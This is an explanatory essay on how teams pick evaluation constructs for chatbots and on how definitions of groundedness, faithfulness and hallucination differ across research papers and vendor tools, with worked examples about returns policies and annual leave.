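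This premise also requires that nobody asks for a definition. P15 had called her session to find out what everyone was talking about. If the session worked, it should have reduced an ambiguous word's advantage.

The conclusion is true in the model, but it applies to more than vetoes. Suppose the second team also considers a fifth construct, "quality", which the managers take to mean usefulness, the designers tone, and the engineers retrieval accuracy. Everyone then ranks quality equal to their first choice, and nobody votes against it. But quality would also beat usefulness, tone and retrieval accuracy in direct comparisons, each time by 6 to 0 with three people indifferent, and it would beat groundedness 9 to 0. An ambiguous word can therefore win under almost any voting method, because people with different preferences can each take it to mean what they prefer.

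The veto rule does make it easier in one respect for an ambiguous word to win, because the word only has to suggest something people can tolerate, rather than suggest to many of them the thing they want most. Changing the voting method would not solve the problem, but voting on short definitions instead of single words would help. If the shop's team had to vote on "quality, meaning that the customer can tell what to do next", the designers and engineers would remember their objections.

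P15's own explanation suggests that her team chose groundedness for its clarity rather than its ambiguity. She said it was the construct the product managers could understand best, and people usually find ambiguous terms harder to understand. Her team could probably have chosen a much more ambiguous term, such as usefulness or quality itself, and would have been more likely to do so if ambiguity had mattered most.

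A word can seem clear to everyone because each person already has a meaning for it. P15 framed the question as whether the answer was "grounded in the documents that the customers provided". This wording specifies which documents to use but doesn't define "grounded", which has several competing meanings. A manager and an engineer could both find the question clear and still give different answers about the same reply.

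The team could have tested the two explanations with little effort by asking the managers, designers and engineers to label the same 20 replies separately before discussing them. If their labels had mostly matched, that would have shown that they understood groundedness the same way. If the labels had differed by profession, ambiguity would have better explained why they agreed so easily. Van der Maden and colleagues do not report such a test. Ambiguity therefore remains possible, but ease of understanding is the better-supported explanation for P15's team because she gave it herself.

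### Choosing one option and rejecting the other

The wording of the question might also affect which construct people keep. People asked which construct to drop may think mainly about faults, so they could keep one with few obvious faults even if it had few merits.

*Choosing versus rejecting* (Shafir, 1993) tested this idea on individuals. In one experiment, 170 people imagined being on a jury deciding which of two divorced parents should have sole custody of a child. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems and an extremely active social life.

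When people were asked which parent to award custody to, 64% chose Parent B. When the question was which parent to deny custody to, 55% also chose Parent B. If awarding and denying were two ways of making the same decision, those figures should add up to about 100%, but they came to 119%. Parent A, the average parent, would get custody from 36% of the people who were awarding it and from 55% of those who were denying it.

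Shafir's explanation was that people give more weight to merits when they choose and to faults when they reject. An option with strong merits and strong faults is therefore chosen and rejected more than its share. He found the same pattern in eight problems, which covered custody, holidays, courses, lotteries, ice cream and political candidates. In the seven problems with two options, the percentage who chose the option with stronger merits and faults plus the percentage who rejected it ranged from 110% to 125%.

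Attempts to repeat the experiments had mixed results. Klein and colleagues gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries and found a small effect in the opposite direction, as quoted in *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues then ran all eight problems with 1,026 people in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021). The average effect was practically zero, with two problems giving results similar to Shafir's, two giving opposite results and four showing no effect.

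Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for an explanation that the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. He argued that people feel a greater need to justify choosing than rejecting, so they give more weight to every difference between the options when they choose. This helps whichever option is more attractive overall. In two problems, the less popular option did better when people had to reject one. In one lottery problem, 85% chose the more striking lottery, but only 67% kept it when asked which to give up. In the problem about political candidates, only 9% voted for the more striking candidate, but 29% kept that candidate when asked whom to reject.

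In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied that the old descriptions no longer had the same effect on readers. They asked people to rate each parent's attributes from −5 to 5. Attributes meant to be neutral were now rated quite positive, with a relatively stable social life averaging 2.62 and average working hours 2.03. The ratings from the original experiment have been lost, so nobody can measure the change directly. Shafir and Cheek then used the new ratings to write two versions of the custody problem with a more neutral average parent. Both reproduced the original effect.

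The next table gives the share of people whose answer would leave the child with the average parent.

| Version of the custody problem | People | When awarding custody | When denying custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir, original | 170 | 36% | 55% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, same wording | 1,026 | 46% | 48% |
| Shafir and Cheek, first new version | 552 | 29% | 57% |
| Shafir and Cheek, second new version | 564 | 33% | 52% |

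Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025), in *On the process and value of direct close replications*, maintained that only two of the eight original problems had replicated and that their data suggested Wedell's explanation. The new versions show that the effect can occur when researchers carefully match a neutral option with one that has strong merits and faults, but not that it is common. Constructs for evaluating chatbots are not matched in this way.

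If Shafir is right, asking a team which construct to reject favors a bland one over one with conspicuous strengths and weaknesses. If Wedell is right, it favors the construct that people find less attractive, whether or not it is bland. In all these experiments, individuals chose between described options, so it is uncertain whether either effect would occur in a meeting. A team can guard against both by asking each person which construct they would most like to measure and which they would drop. If the two questions lead to different decisions, the team should not let the wording decide.

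### When it makes sense to settle

One respectable argument for accepting an option that nobody loves comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that people seldom have the information or the capacity to find the best option. They can instead decide what would be good enough and take an option that meets that standard. Someone selling a house, for example, can set an acceptable price and sell when an offer reaches it, without knowing what every possible buyer would pay. Simon later called this *satisficing*. Van der Maden and colleagues use the same word for a different practice, changing one part of a system at a time and checking the result.

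The shop's team would be satisficing if it decided in advance what a construct had to do and adopted one that did it well enough. It might require a construct that catches replies promising refunds the shop does not offer, and choose groundedness because it meets that requirement. A slightly better construct might exist, but the team would not need to look for it, especially if the search would take months.

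Choosing the least-rejected construct, however, sets no minimum standard. If all four constructs are bad, one will still attract the fewest objections. A minimum standard would also have to concern what the construct measures. Nine colleagues may find groundedness acceptable while customers complain about something it does not cover, such as replies that quote the policy correctly but never answer the question. Simon's argument therefore fails when a construct's only qualification is that colleagues tolerate it. It is also weak when trying another construct would take only an afternoon.

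The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a different defence in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which is that people can often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. Some people want to protect an endangered species for religious reasons and others because it may be useful to humans, but they can support the same law. If they had to settle that disagreement first, they might not protect anything.

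Evaluators can agree on a label without having to agree on the reasons for it. Suppose a reply promises free return shipping, which the shop does not offer and no document mentions. A manager marks the reply as a failure because the promise would cost the shop money, and an engineer does the same because no document supports it.

But the agreement in Sunstein's example is about a particular case, while P15's colleagues agreed on a word. Sunstein also discussed this second kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as when everyone agrees that murder is wrong but not about whether abortion is murder. A team that agrees to measure groundedness but disagrees about individual replies is in the same position, and it cannot label replies consistently until someone settles the disputed cases.

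Even agreement on cases has limits when a judge model does the labelling. The team can agree on 50 replies, but the judge must label thousands that nobody has discussed. The manager and the engineer would disagree about a reply that mentions a real discount that the documents don't mention, and the judge could not infer from their earlier agreement how to label it. Sunstein's defence works best when a team makes a limited number of decisions itself and can stop to discuss the difficult ones.

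The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer showed how loosely defined things can help people work together. In *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), they studied the early decades of a zoology museum at Berkeley, where scientists depended on amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators. These groups wanted different things from the museum but could cooperate through shared items such as specimens and maps of California. Star and Griesemer called these items *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing.

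Gur-Arieh and colleagues list boundary objects among several cases where loose language keeps a coalition together. Protesters with different grievances can all chant "we are the 99%", and diplomats sometimes leave a clause open so that states with different interests can sign. At the shop, managers who want fewer complaints and engineers who want better retrieval might similarly both support work on groundedness, and the project might never get a budget without both groups.

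The difficulty begins when the team needs a score, because someone has to decide whether each reply passes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that defining a shared term can reveal that people had always meant different things by it, and so break up the coalition. They cite work on machine learning in criminal justice, where policymakers had to state objectives they had previously left open. This exposed trade-offs they had been able to avoid discussing.

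The engineer who writes the judge's instructions may also pick one meaning of groundedness while the managers continue to assume another. Nobody notices, because the score on the dashboard still has the same name. Everyone continues to support the metric, but they draw different conclusions from the score.

The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, dealt with this by giving collectors detailed instructions for preserving animals and recording where they had found them. Star and Griesemer considered these standard methods as important to the museum's success as the boundary objects. Trappers had to fill in the form correctly, whether or not they shared Grinnell's theories about evolution. The shop's team could likewise keep "groundedness" as the name of the project and use narrower names for what it counts, such as "share of claims supported by the returns policy".

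## What groundedness means and how it differs from accuracy

P15 did not define "grounded" in her question to her team, and published definitions differ on which sources count, whether to judge single claims or whole answers, and what scale to use. A reply that passes under one definition can therefore fail under another.

### Two definitions from Google

Dialogue researchers were already using the word "groundedness" when Google described LaMDA, a family of language models for conversation. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop the models from making statements that sounded plausible but contradicted established sources. Among the responses that made claims about the outside world, they calculated the percentage whose claims "can be supported by authoritative external sources".

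Almost anything a person could look up might serve as a source. The models responded to 784 turns of conversation, and three crowdworkers judged by majority vote whether each response contained factual claims and whether a known source confirmed them. For example, "Rafael Nadal is the winner of Roland Garros 2020" is a grounded response, even if the model has not read any source that confirms it.

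Responses such as "That's a great idea" make no claim about the world, so they do not affect the groundedness score. A model could therefore score 100% by making only one claim in a hundred responses, provided a source supports it. A second metric, informativeness, would reveal this because it divides the number of supported responses by the number of all responses. If 40 responses in 100 make claims and sources support 30 of them, groundedness is 75% and informativeness is 30%. The model that made only one claim would score 1% on informativeness.

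A month earlier, another group at Google had published a stricter test, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The test requires a system to supply a source along with its statement. The statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement.

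The reader must first work out what the statement means in the conversation. Suppose someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The statement to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The reader must also interpret the statement as of a fixed time, because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

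Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output in two stages. The annotators first saw the output without its source and decided whether they could understand it. If they could, they saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the output. An output failed if even one detail was unsupported, or if its wording misrepresented the source or left out important context. The score is the percentage of understandable outputs that pass.

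A statement can meet either definition and still be false. Thoppilan and colleagues state that grounding in known sources does not guarantee factual accuracy, and Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. LaMDA's metric comes closer to measuring truth because its crowdworkers could look for other sources, while the AIS annotators had to use the one they were given.

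### What current software measures

Companies that sell evaluation software usually judge groundedness only against the material supplied to the model, which they call the context. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* gives this criterion for groundedness: "The response contains information included only in the context." If a clothing shop's chatbot had only the returns policy as context and mentioned Nadal's victory, the sentence would be ungrounded by this criterion but grounded by the same company's LaMDA definition.

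In that template, groundedness is one part of a 1-to-5 rating of summary quality. An ungrounded summary gets 1, and a grounded summary that ignores the instructions gets 2. The higher marks depend on whether the summary is also concise and fluent. Google has a separate template for groundedness alone. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, that template requires every aspect of the response to be attributable to the context.

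Databricks' RetrievalGroundedness judge checks whether a response is "factually supported by the provided context". That context can include tool results as well as retrieved documents. The judge returns yes or no for the whole response and lists the supported and unsupported statements in its explanation. Amazon Bedrock calls a similar metric faithfulness. arc42 describes Amazon's metric as measuring how well responses avoid hallucination with respect to the retrieved texts.

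Microsoft offers more than one groundedness evaluator. According to its *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, the standard one measures how well a response "aligns with the given context without fabricating content" and scores it from 1 to 5, where a 3 passes by default. Groundedness Pro returns true or false depending on whether the response is "strictly consistent with the context".

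| Definition | Sources that count | Unit judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoppilan and colleagues, groundedness | authoritative external sources | response that makes claims | supported or not |
| Rashkin and colleagues, AIS | source supplied with the output | sentence or whole output | yes or no |
| Google Cloud, groundedness in summaries | supplied context | whole summary | part of a 1–5 quality rating |
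| Databricks, RetrievalGroundedness | retrieved documents or tool results | whole response | yes or no |
| Microsoft, Groundedness | supplied context | whole response | 1–5, passing at 3 |
| Microsoft, Groundedness Pro | supplied context | whole response | true or false |

### Two definitions in one file

Microsoft's documentation separates groundedness from completeness. It compares groundedness to precision, meaning that the response contains nothing from outside the context, and completeness to recall, meaning that the response leaves out nothing important. But some of Microsoft's software combines the two. *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, a file in a Microsoft software library, contains the instructions for a judge model that scores groundedness. The file has two definitions of groundedness, and the software chooses between them based on whether it has the user's question.

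Without the question, groundedness is "how faithfully a response adheres to the information provided in the CONTEXT", and a response loses a point for omitting essential details. With the question, groundedness covers the answer's "relevance, accuracy, and completeness", judged only from the context. The scores have different meanings in the two versions:

| Score | Without the user's question | With the user's question |
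|---|---|---|
| 1 | unrelated to the context | unrelated to the question or the context |
| 2 | contradicts the context | on topic, but does not answer the question |
| 3 | accurate, with unsupported additions | tries to answer, but gives incorrect information |
| 4 | leaves out essential details | correct, but incomplete |
| 5 | fully supported and complete | fully correct and complete |

Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer that returns are open for 90 days when the policy allows 30. The reply should score 2 when it is evaluated without the customer's question, because it contradicts the policy. If the programmer also passes in the question, the same reply should score 3 because it is an attempt to answer.

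When the question is included, the false reply even scores higher than a true one. Suppose a customer asked how long they had to return a jacket and the chatbot replied only that items must be unworn. The reply would get 2 for failing to answer the question, even though the policy supports every word. A shop might reasonably want to penalise that reply, but a measure of support should not rank it below an invented deadline.

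Microsoft's earlier instructions used yet another standard. *Evaluation and monitoring metrics for generative AI*, from when Microsoft's development platform was called Azure AI Studio, reproduces a prompt that told the judge to give 5 if the answer followed logically from the context and 1 if it was logically false. An answer could leave something out and still get a 5. Suppose the context reports that profits rose by 20%, the highest growth in the company's history, and the response mentions only the 20% rise. That response would get a 5 under the earlier prompt, but the newer file uses almost the same response as its example of a 4.

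The scoring also differs in Microsoft's Python package. According to a guide from Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, a score of 1 there means the response directly contradicts the context. In the file described above, a contradiction gets a 2 or 3. All of these scores have the same name and run from 1 to 5.

### Counting claims or rating the whole answer

A common metric for groundedness is the share of supported claims:

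**groundedness = number of supported claims ÷ total number of claims**

Athina, another company that sells evaluation tools, gives an example in its documentation that scores sentences instead of claims. The context describes who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator and how much it invests. A response repeats this in two sentences and adds a third, stating that Y Combinator takes 7% of each company's equity. The context does not mention equity, so two of the three sentences have support and the score is 0.67. Whether Y Combinator really takes 7% does not affect the score. The same check also marks the whole response as a failure.

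Two chatbots can have the same share of supported claims but very different pass rates. Suppose each writes ten replies of ten claims, and 90% of its claims are supported. The first chatbot makes one unsupported claim in every reply, while the second makes all ten of its unsupported claims in the same reply. If one unsupported claim fails a reply, as in the AIS test, none of the first chatbot's replies pass, while 90% of the second's do.

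Applying the formula to several replies also requires choosing how to average. If one reply has nine supported claims and another has a single unsupported claim, counting all ten claims together gives 90%, but scoring each reply separately and averaging the two scores gives 50%. The first method gives long replies more influence, while the second treats every reply equally.

A reply such as "I'll ask a colleague to help you" contains no factual claims, so the formula would divide zero by zero. An evaluator can leave such replies out, as Thoppilan and colleagues did, or give them a score by convention. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring support, but a chatbot that passes every difficult question to a colleague may then score very well.

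Every claim counts the same in the formula. An unsupported remark about the jacket's popularity lowers the score as much as an invented promise of a refund. A judge that rates the whole answer can treat the promise as more serious, but its rating may not show how much weight it gave each problem. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, judge models gave a single whole number, from 1 to 5 for summaries and from 1 to 3 for retrieval-augmented generation. A 2 on the shorter scale could mean one serious invention or several trivial ones. A share of 0.9 is easier to interpret if readers know how the evaluator divided the text into claims.

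### A supported answer can be false

In *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly (2024) distinguish checking an output against a collection of documents the user has chosen (grounding) from checking it against commonly agreed knowledge about the world (factuality).

Suppose the shop extended its returns period from 30 to 60 days on Monday but forgot to update the policy document. The answer "You have 30 days" is now false, although it is grounded in the document, and the correct answer, "You have 60 days", is ungrounded. Kenthapadi and colleagues likewise treat a claim as ungrounded if it disagrees with the chosen documents, even if it has good support elsewhere.

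An example in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* shows how a groundedness check could mislead a customer. A user asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot replies that it is 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." Microsoft's software marks the reply as ungrounded and can automatically replace it with "The interest rate is 4.5%", leaving out the date. If the rate had since risen to 5%, the software would have replaced a true answer with a false one. The replacement would probably fail the AIS test too, because the source gives the rate for July 2024 and the user asked for the current one.

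Microsoft sensibly advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, since a groundedness score doesn't measure whether the source is correct. But the same page blurs the difference between groundedness and accuracy by defining ungrounded information as "non-factual or inaccurate from what was present in the source materials". "Non-factual" suggests a test of truth, while the rest of the phrase describes a comparison with the source. The earlier Microsoft guide states more clearly that a factually correct response is ungrounded if nobody can verify it against the sources provided.

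A claim can also be missing from the documents without contradicting them. Suppose one customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the Leeds branch accepts returns, and another asks about the York branch. The chatbot says yes to both. Only Leeds accepts returns, but the shop's documents mention neither branch. Both replies are ungrounded, and comparing them with the documents cannot show which one is true.

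The shop may still prefer to measure groundedness, because checking accuracy might mean phoning both branches. It may also want to prevent unsupported answers that happen to be true, since it can't tell them from false ones in advance. Kenthapadi and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to rely only on articles the company considers authoritative.

### A supported answer can be useless

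Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether they can return a jacket, and it replies, "We deliver within five working days." If this sentence is true and appears on the shop's delivery page, the reply is accurate and grounded, but it is irrelevant because the customer asked about returns.

Relevance therefore needs its own check. Kenthapadi and colleagues list it separately from whether the retrieved passages support the answer. Li and colleagues at Wells Fargo treat groundedness, relevance and completeness as three metrics. They also train a separate model for each metric to predict when a judge will agree with human experts, which avoids assuming that a good judge of one metric is a good judge of the others.

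A reply can answer the right question and still leave out something the customer needs. "You can return unworn items within 30 days of delivery" is grounded, but a customer whose jacket arrived 35 days ago would want to know that the shop may offer store credit. The formula cannot detect this omission because it counts only the claims that the reply makes. To measure completeness, an evaluator has to list what the reply should have contained and count how many of those items it includes.

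The AIS test is a partial exception. Its annotators fail an output that misrepresents the source by leaving out important context. They might fail "You can return the jacket within 30 days" because it omits that the jacket must be unworn. They would have less reason to fail a reply for not mentioning store credit, since what the reply does say is still correct.

### Attribution, faithfulness and hallucination

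Rashkin and colleagues define attribution as the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. This resembles groundedness, but their test requires the system to identify its source. If the chatbot gives the correct returns period but links to the privacy notice, its reply is grounded in the shop's returns policy but attributed to the wrong document.

Thoppilan and colleagues reported support and citation separately. Known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the world, and its citation accuracy was 65%. The citation metric excludes well-known facts, such as horses having four legs, so the difference between the two figures does not show how many supported responses lacked a citation.

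Faithfulness is often another word for groundedness, but Kenthapadi and colleagues distinguish the two. Grounding concerns the whole collection of documents, while answer faithfulness concerns the passages retrieved for a particular question. Suppose the shop's software retrieves only the delivery page, but the model has learned the returns period elsewhere and states it correctly. An evaluator who sees only the delivery page would call the answer unfaithful, even though the returns policy in the collection supports it.

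Definitions differ on how groundedness relates to hallucination. Databricks treats any statement that lacks support in the context as a hallucination. Microsoft, in an early description, called hallucination a broader concept that generally includes ungroundedness, along with other fabricated, false or misleading content. Kenthapadi and colleagues hold that an ungrounded claim need not be a hallucination if it has good support outside the chosen documents.

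The true answer about the Leeds branch is therefore a hallucination according to Databricks, but could be merely ungrounded according to Kenthapadi and colleagues. A company that advertises a low hallucination rate should say which definition it uses.

### How researchers define hallucination

Academic definitions of hallucination also vary. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers from 2019 to 2024 in which people checked generated text for hallucinations. The papers contained 64 separate evaluations.

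Their definitions differed in whether people checked the output against the input, external knowledge or the rest of the output. Most evaluations used the input. Only seven papers used external knowledge, and the source was unclear for 11. Few used external knowledge partly because 31 of the evaluations concerned summaries, which people naturally compare with the original text.

Definitions also differed over whether a statement must contradict the source to count as an error or need only be unverifiable. The answers about Leeds and York would both be errors only under the second rule. Schmidtová and colleagues found that papers were generally vague on this point.

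Third, researchers differed in how finely they sorted errors. Twenty-four papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, while 20 distinguished several types or degrees. One paper separated errors serious enough to warrant a newspaper correction from errors most readers would not notice. Evaluations that record only whether an error occurred cannot make this distinction.

Five papers did not define hallucination, and some of the definitions in the others were not much help. One scoring guide gave 0 for "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 for even one incorrect thing or for gibberish, so an unintelligible summary and a clear summary with one wrong date would receive the same score. Another definition, for medical notes, counted missing information that could lead to treatment errors, so it included completeness.

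These counts involved some judgement. One member of the team read each paper and two later rechecked the results, but the team did not measure how well its readers agreed. It also gave priority to papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often. Those papers may define hallucination more carefully than papers that discuss it in passing, so definitions in the wider literature could be worse.

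### Why the names mislead

Groundedness scores can be as hard to compare as fluency scores. Suppose the shop tests its chatbot with Databricks' judge and finds that every reply is grounded. It then switches to Microsoft's file, which takes off a point when a reply leaves out essential details, and the average falls to 4 out of 5. A manager might conclude that the chatbot has started inventing things, even though its replies have not changed and everything in them is supported.

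Metrics with different names can also measure overlapping properties. Microsoft says its relevance evaluator measures the "accuracy, completeness, and direct relevance" of a response to the question. *GroundednessEvaluator.cs* includes nearly the same properties in groundedness when it has the user's question, though only the groundedness evaluator tells its judge to rely exclusively on the context. A team that used both evaluators might think it had measured two separate properties, but one incomplete answer could lower both scores.

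Sometimes different names refer to nearly the same construct. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses "context adherence" for whether a model grounds its responses in the retrieved context. Databricks calls a similar property groundedness, and Amazon calls it faithfulness. A team that got good results on all three would have measured much the same thing three times, and would still not know whether its chatbot had answered users' questions.

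## Hard cases that a definition of groundedness must settle

A team that has agreed to check answers against the documents supplied to the model still has to decide how to treat paraphrase and rounding, inference, background knowledge, common knowledge, dropped conditions, conflicting documents, opinions, and refusals, and how to divide an answer into claims. Depending on these decisions, the same answer can score anywhere from 0 to 0.80.

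### One answer about annual leave

Suppose an employee asks her company's chatbot about annual leave. The staff handbook reads, "Staff with 12 months' service get 25 days' paid leave. Up to 5 unused days carry over if a manager approves." The chatbot's reply makes five claims:

- A: You get 25 days.
- B: That is five working weeks.
- C: You can carry over 5 days.
- D: They must be used by 31 March.
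- E: Leave helps prevent burnout.

Claim D has no support because the handbook does not mention a deadline, though many companies set one like this. The other four are open to argument. A leaves out the 12 months' service, and C leaves out the manager's approval. B assumes that staff work five days a week. Most people would agree with E, but the handbook contains nothing about burnout.

| Rulings | Claims that count as supported | Score |
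|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge (E) counts as supported | A, B, C, E | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Common knowledge stays out of the count | A, B, C | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Common knowledge counts as unsupported | A, B, C | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| As in the row above, and background assumptions (B) also fail | A, C | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| As in the row above, and dropped conditions (A, C) also fail | none | 0/5 = 0 |

Five evaluators could produce these five scores without any of them misreading the reply or the handbook.

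If a single unsupported claim fails the whole reply, this reply fails in every row because of D, and the rulings on the other claims don't change the result. Without D, the reply would pass under the first two sets of rulings and fail under the other three.

### Paraphrase and rounding

In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) asked four commercial AI systems for the revenue of a fictional company, Acme, in the second quarter of 2025. The source, a paragraph from a quarterly report, included the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". One system repeated the figure alone, another quoted the whole phrase, and a third rounded the figure to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that revenue in the quarter was US$847.2 million, which fits the question better but assumes that "revenue" in the question means total revenue.

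An ordinary groundedness check would pass all four. A journalist writing a headline would probably accept any of them, but an accountant reconciling two reports would want the missing $200,000. Rounding can also misstate what a reader is entitled to. If the handbook gave part-time staff 12.5 days and the chatbot told them 13, the answer would overstate their entitlement by half a day.

A definition of groundedness can allow paraphrase in claims but require exact wording in the quotations that support them. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. The models could phrase the claims as they liked, but software checked the quotations against the guidelines, allowing only small differences such as capital letters or an ellipsis. This suits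 clinicians who need to check an answer without opening the guideline.

### Inference and background knowledge

Sarkar and colleagues show that "supported" covers several different relationships, using the source sentence "The cat sat on the mat". "The cat is able to sit" is a deduction from it, while "An animal sat on the mat" also requires the reader to know that a cat is an animal. Few evaluators would mark either sentence as unsupported.

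Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, drew a line between the two using logic. A sentence *s* is faithful to a document *D* if *D* implies *s*, even if *D* never states it. Sometimes *D* does not imply *s* alone but does when combined with outside knowledge *K*:

**D ⊭ s, but D ∪ K ⊨ s**

Ding and colleagues put sentences that require outside knowledge to verify in a separate category, Out-Dependent. In one example, the document mentioned that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credited him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. To connect the two, a reader must know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, which a golf fan would know but anyone else would have to look up.

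Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models. They judged about 74% of them faithful, 15% unfaithful and 9% Out-Dependent. The rest stated no facts or had more than one reading. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate could be about 6% or 22%, depending on whether an evaluator counts the second group as errors.

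Claim B in the leave example is Out-Dependent. An employer can safely accept it if all staff work five days a week, but not if some work part-time, because someone who works four days a week and gets 25 days has more than six weeks off. In general, background knowledge is safest to allow when the intended readers share it and it holds for all of them.

Inference is harder to judge when the evidence makes a conclusion likely but does not imply it. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) deals with AI agents that store notes about their users. It instructs a judge model to accept an inferred interest if several independent signals point to it, but not if it rests on a single weak signal. Claims about a user's values need stronger evidence, such as a conviction the user has stated. These rules suit an agent that recommends films, since people rarely list their interests and the agent has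 to generalise from what they do.

They would be too generous for a chatbot that tells staff what they are owed. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write long answers using only a supplied document. The instructions for two of its three judge models required "straightforward, indisputable" evidence before a sentence could count as supported. The annotation guidelines in *VetScore* (2026), for answers to veterinary questions, fall in between and accept whatever an annotator can "reasonably" infer from the cited excerpts. Two careful annotators could follow that instruction and still disagree about B.

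### Common knowledge

Unlike claim B, claim E does not build on anything in the handbook. It may still be true, and evaluators have treated such remarks in all three ways listed in the table.

Jacovi and colleagues' instructions allowed judges to use world knowledge only if it was "truly trivial". "A week has seven days" would surely qualify, but a claim about the causes of burnout probably would not. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) used a more lenient rule to review a chatbot's 368 responses. If a privacy policy lacked the information a user wanted, general knowledge did not count as hallucination, provided it was correct and the policy did not contradict it. But the chatbot did not tell users which statements came from general knowledge, so a user could have mistaken a common practice for a promise by that company.

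Other evaluators remove common knowledge before they start counting, but they must still decide what is common. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to filter out common knowledge, along with refusals and unfinished sentences. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar filter for answers about videos, which discards statements such as "Cars are vehicles". Human annotators agreed only 73.7% of the time on what to discard, mainly because some missed subtle claims that needed checking.

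Counting remark E as supported would let a chatbot raise its score by padding. If the leave reply contained ten remarks like E instead of one, it would score 13/14, or 0.93, and still give the employee a false deadline. Leaving the remarks out of the count would keep the score at 0.75, and counting them as unsupported would reduce it to 3/14, or 0.21.

An employer who wants to know how often the chatbot invents company policy should leave E out, since an invented deadline matters much more than a platitude about rest. A law firm might count E as unsupported if clients assume that every sentence in its answers comes from the documents. Counting common knowledge as supported makes most sense for teaching materials, where explanations from outside the source are expected, but then someone should check that those explanations are true.

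### Dropped conditions

Whether claim A misleads the employee depends on how long she has worked for the company. If she joined last month, "You get 25 days" is false. If her question mentioned that she had been there for three years, the chatbot did not need to repeat the condition.

Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge not to use the question as evidence, but also not to penalise a claim for omitting a condition that the question already supplied. Under the strictest rulings in the table, if the employee mentioned her three years' service in her question, the reply's score would rise from 0 to 0.20 because A would pass. C would still fail, since her length of service has no bearing on whether her manager approves.

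Conditions missing from a summary are easy to overlook. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) gives the example of a summary that omits the conditions under which a company shares data with third parties. Such a summary may look complete because everything in it bears on the user's question.

Judge models have particular trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made flawed copies of accurate clinical notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

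Rewording the judge's instructions did not fix this. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note, but the more sensitive of the two methods that did this still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A dropped condition may be easier to notice than a missing fact, because the judge has a claim to compare with the source. The employer could still use this approach by listing the conditions attached to each benefit and checking for each one.

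When a chatbot tells people what they are eligible for, a claim that omits a condition should normally count as ungrounded. A recruitment leaflet that summarises the company's benefits in a few lines could reasonably list "25 days' paid leave" without the conditions, especially if it refers readers to the handbook for details.

### Conflicting documents

Companies often forget to delete old policies. If last year's handbook allows 25 days of leave and this year's allows 28, an evaluator who checks only whether some document supports the claim will pass both figures. *ConflictRAG* (2026) gives a medical example in which a search for the recommended vitamin D intake finds 400 IU in a 2010 guideline and 600–800 IU in one from 2020.

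The right answer depends on why the documents disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts disagreements into types, each with its own expected behaviour. If one document is out of date or contains misinformation, the model should choose the correct answer. If the documents express conflicting opinions, choosing one would hide the disagreement. With the most basic of four methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as expected in 74.2% of cases involving outdated or false information, but in only 36.2% of those involving conflicting opinions.

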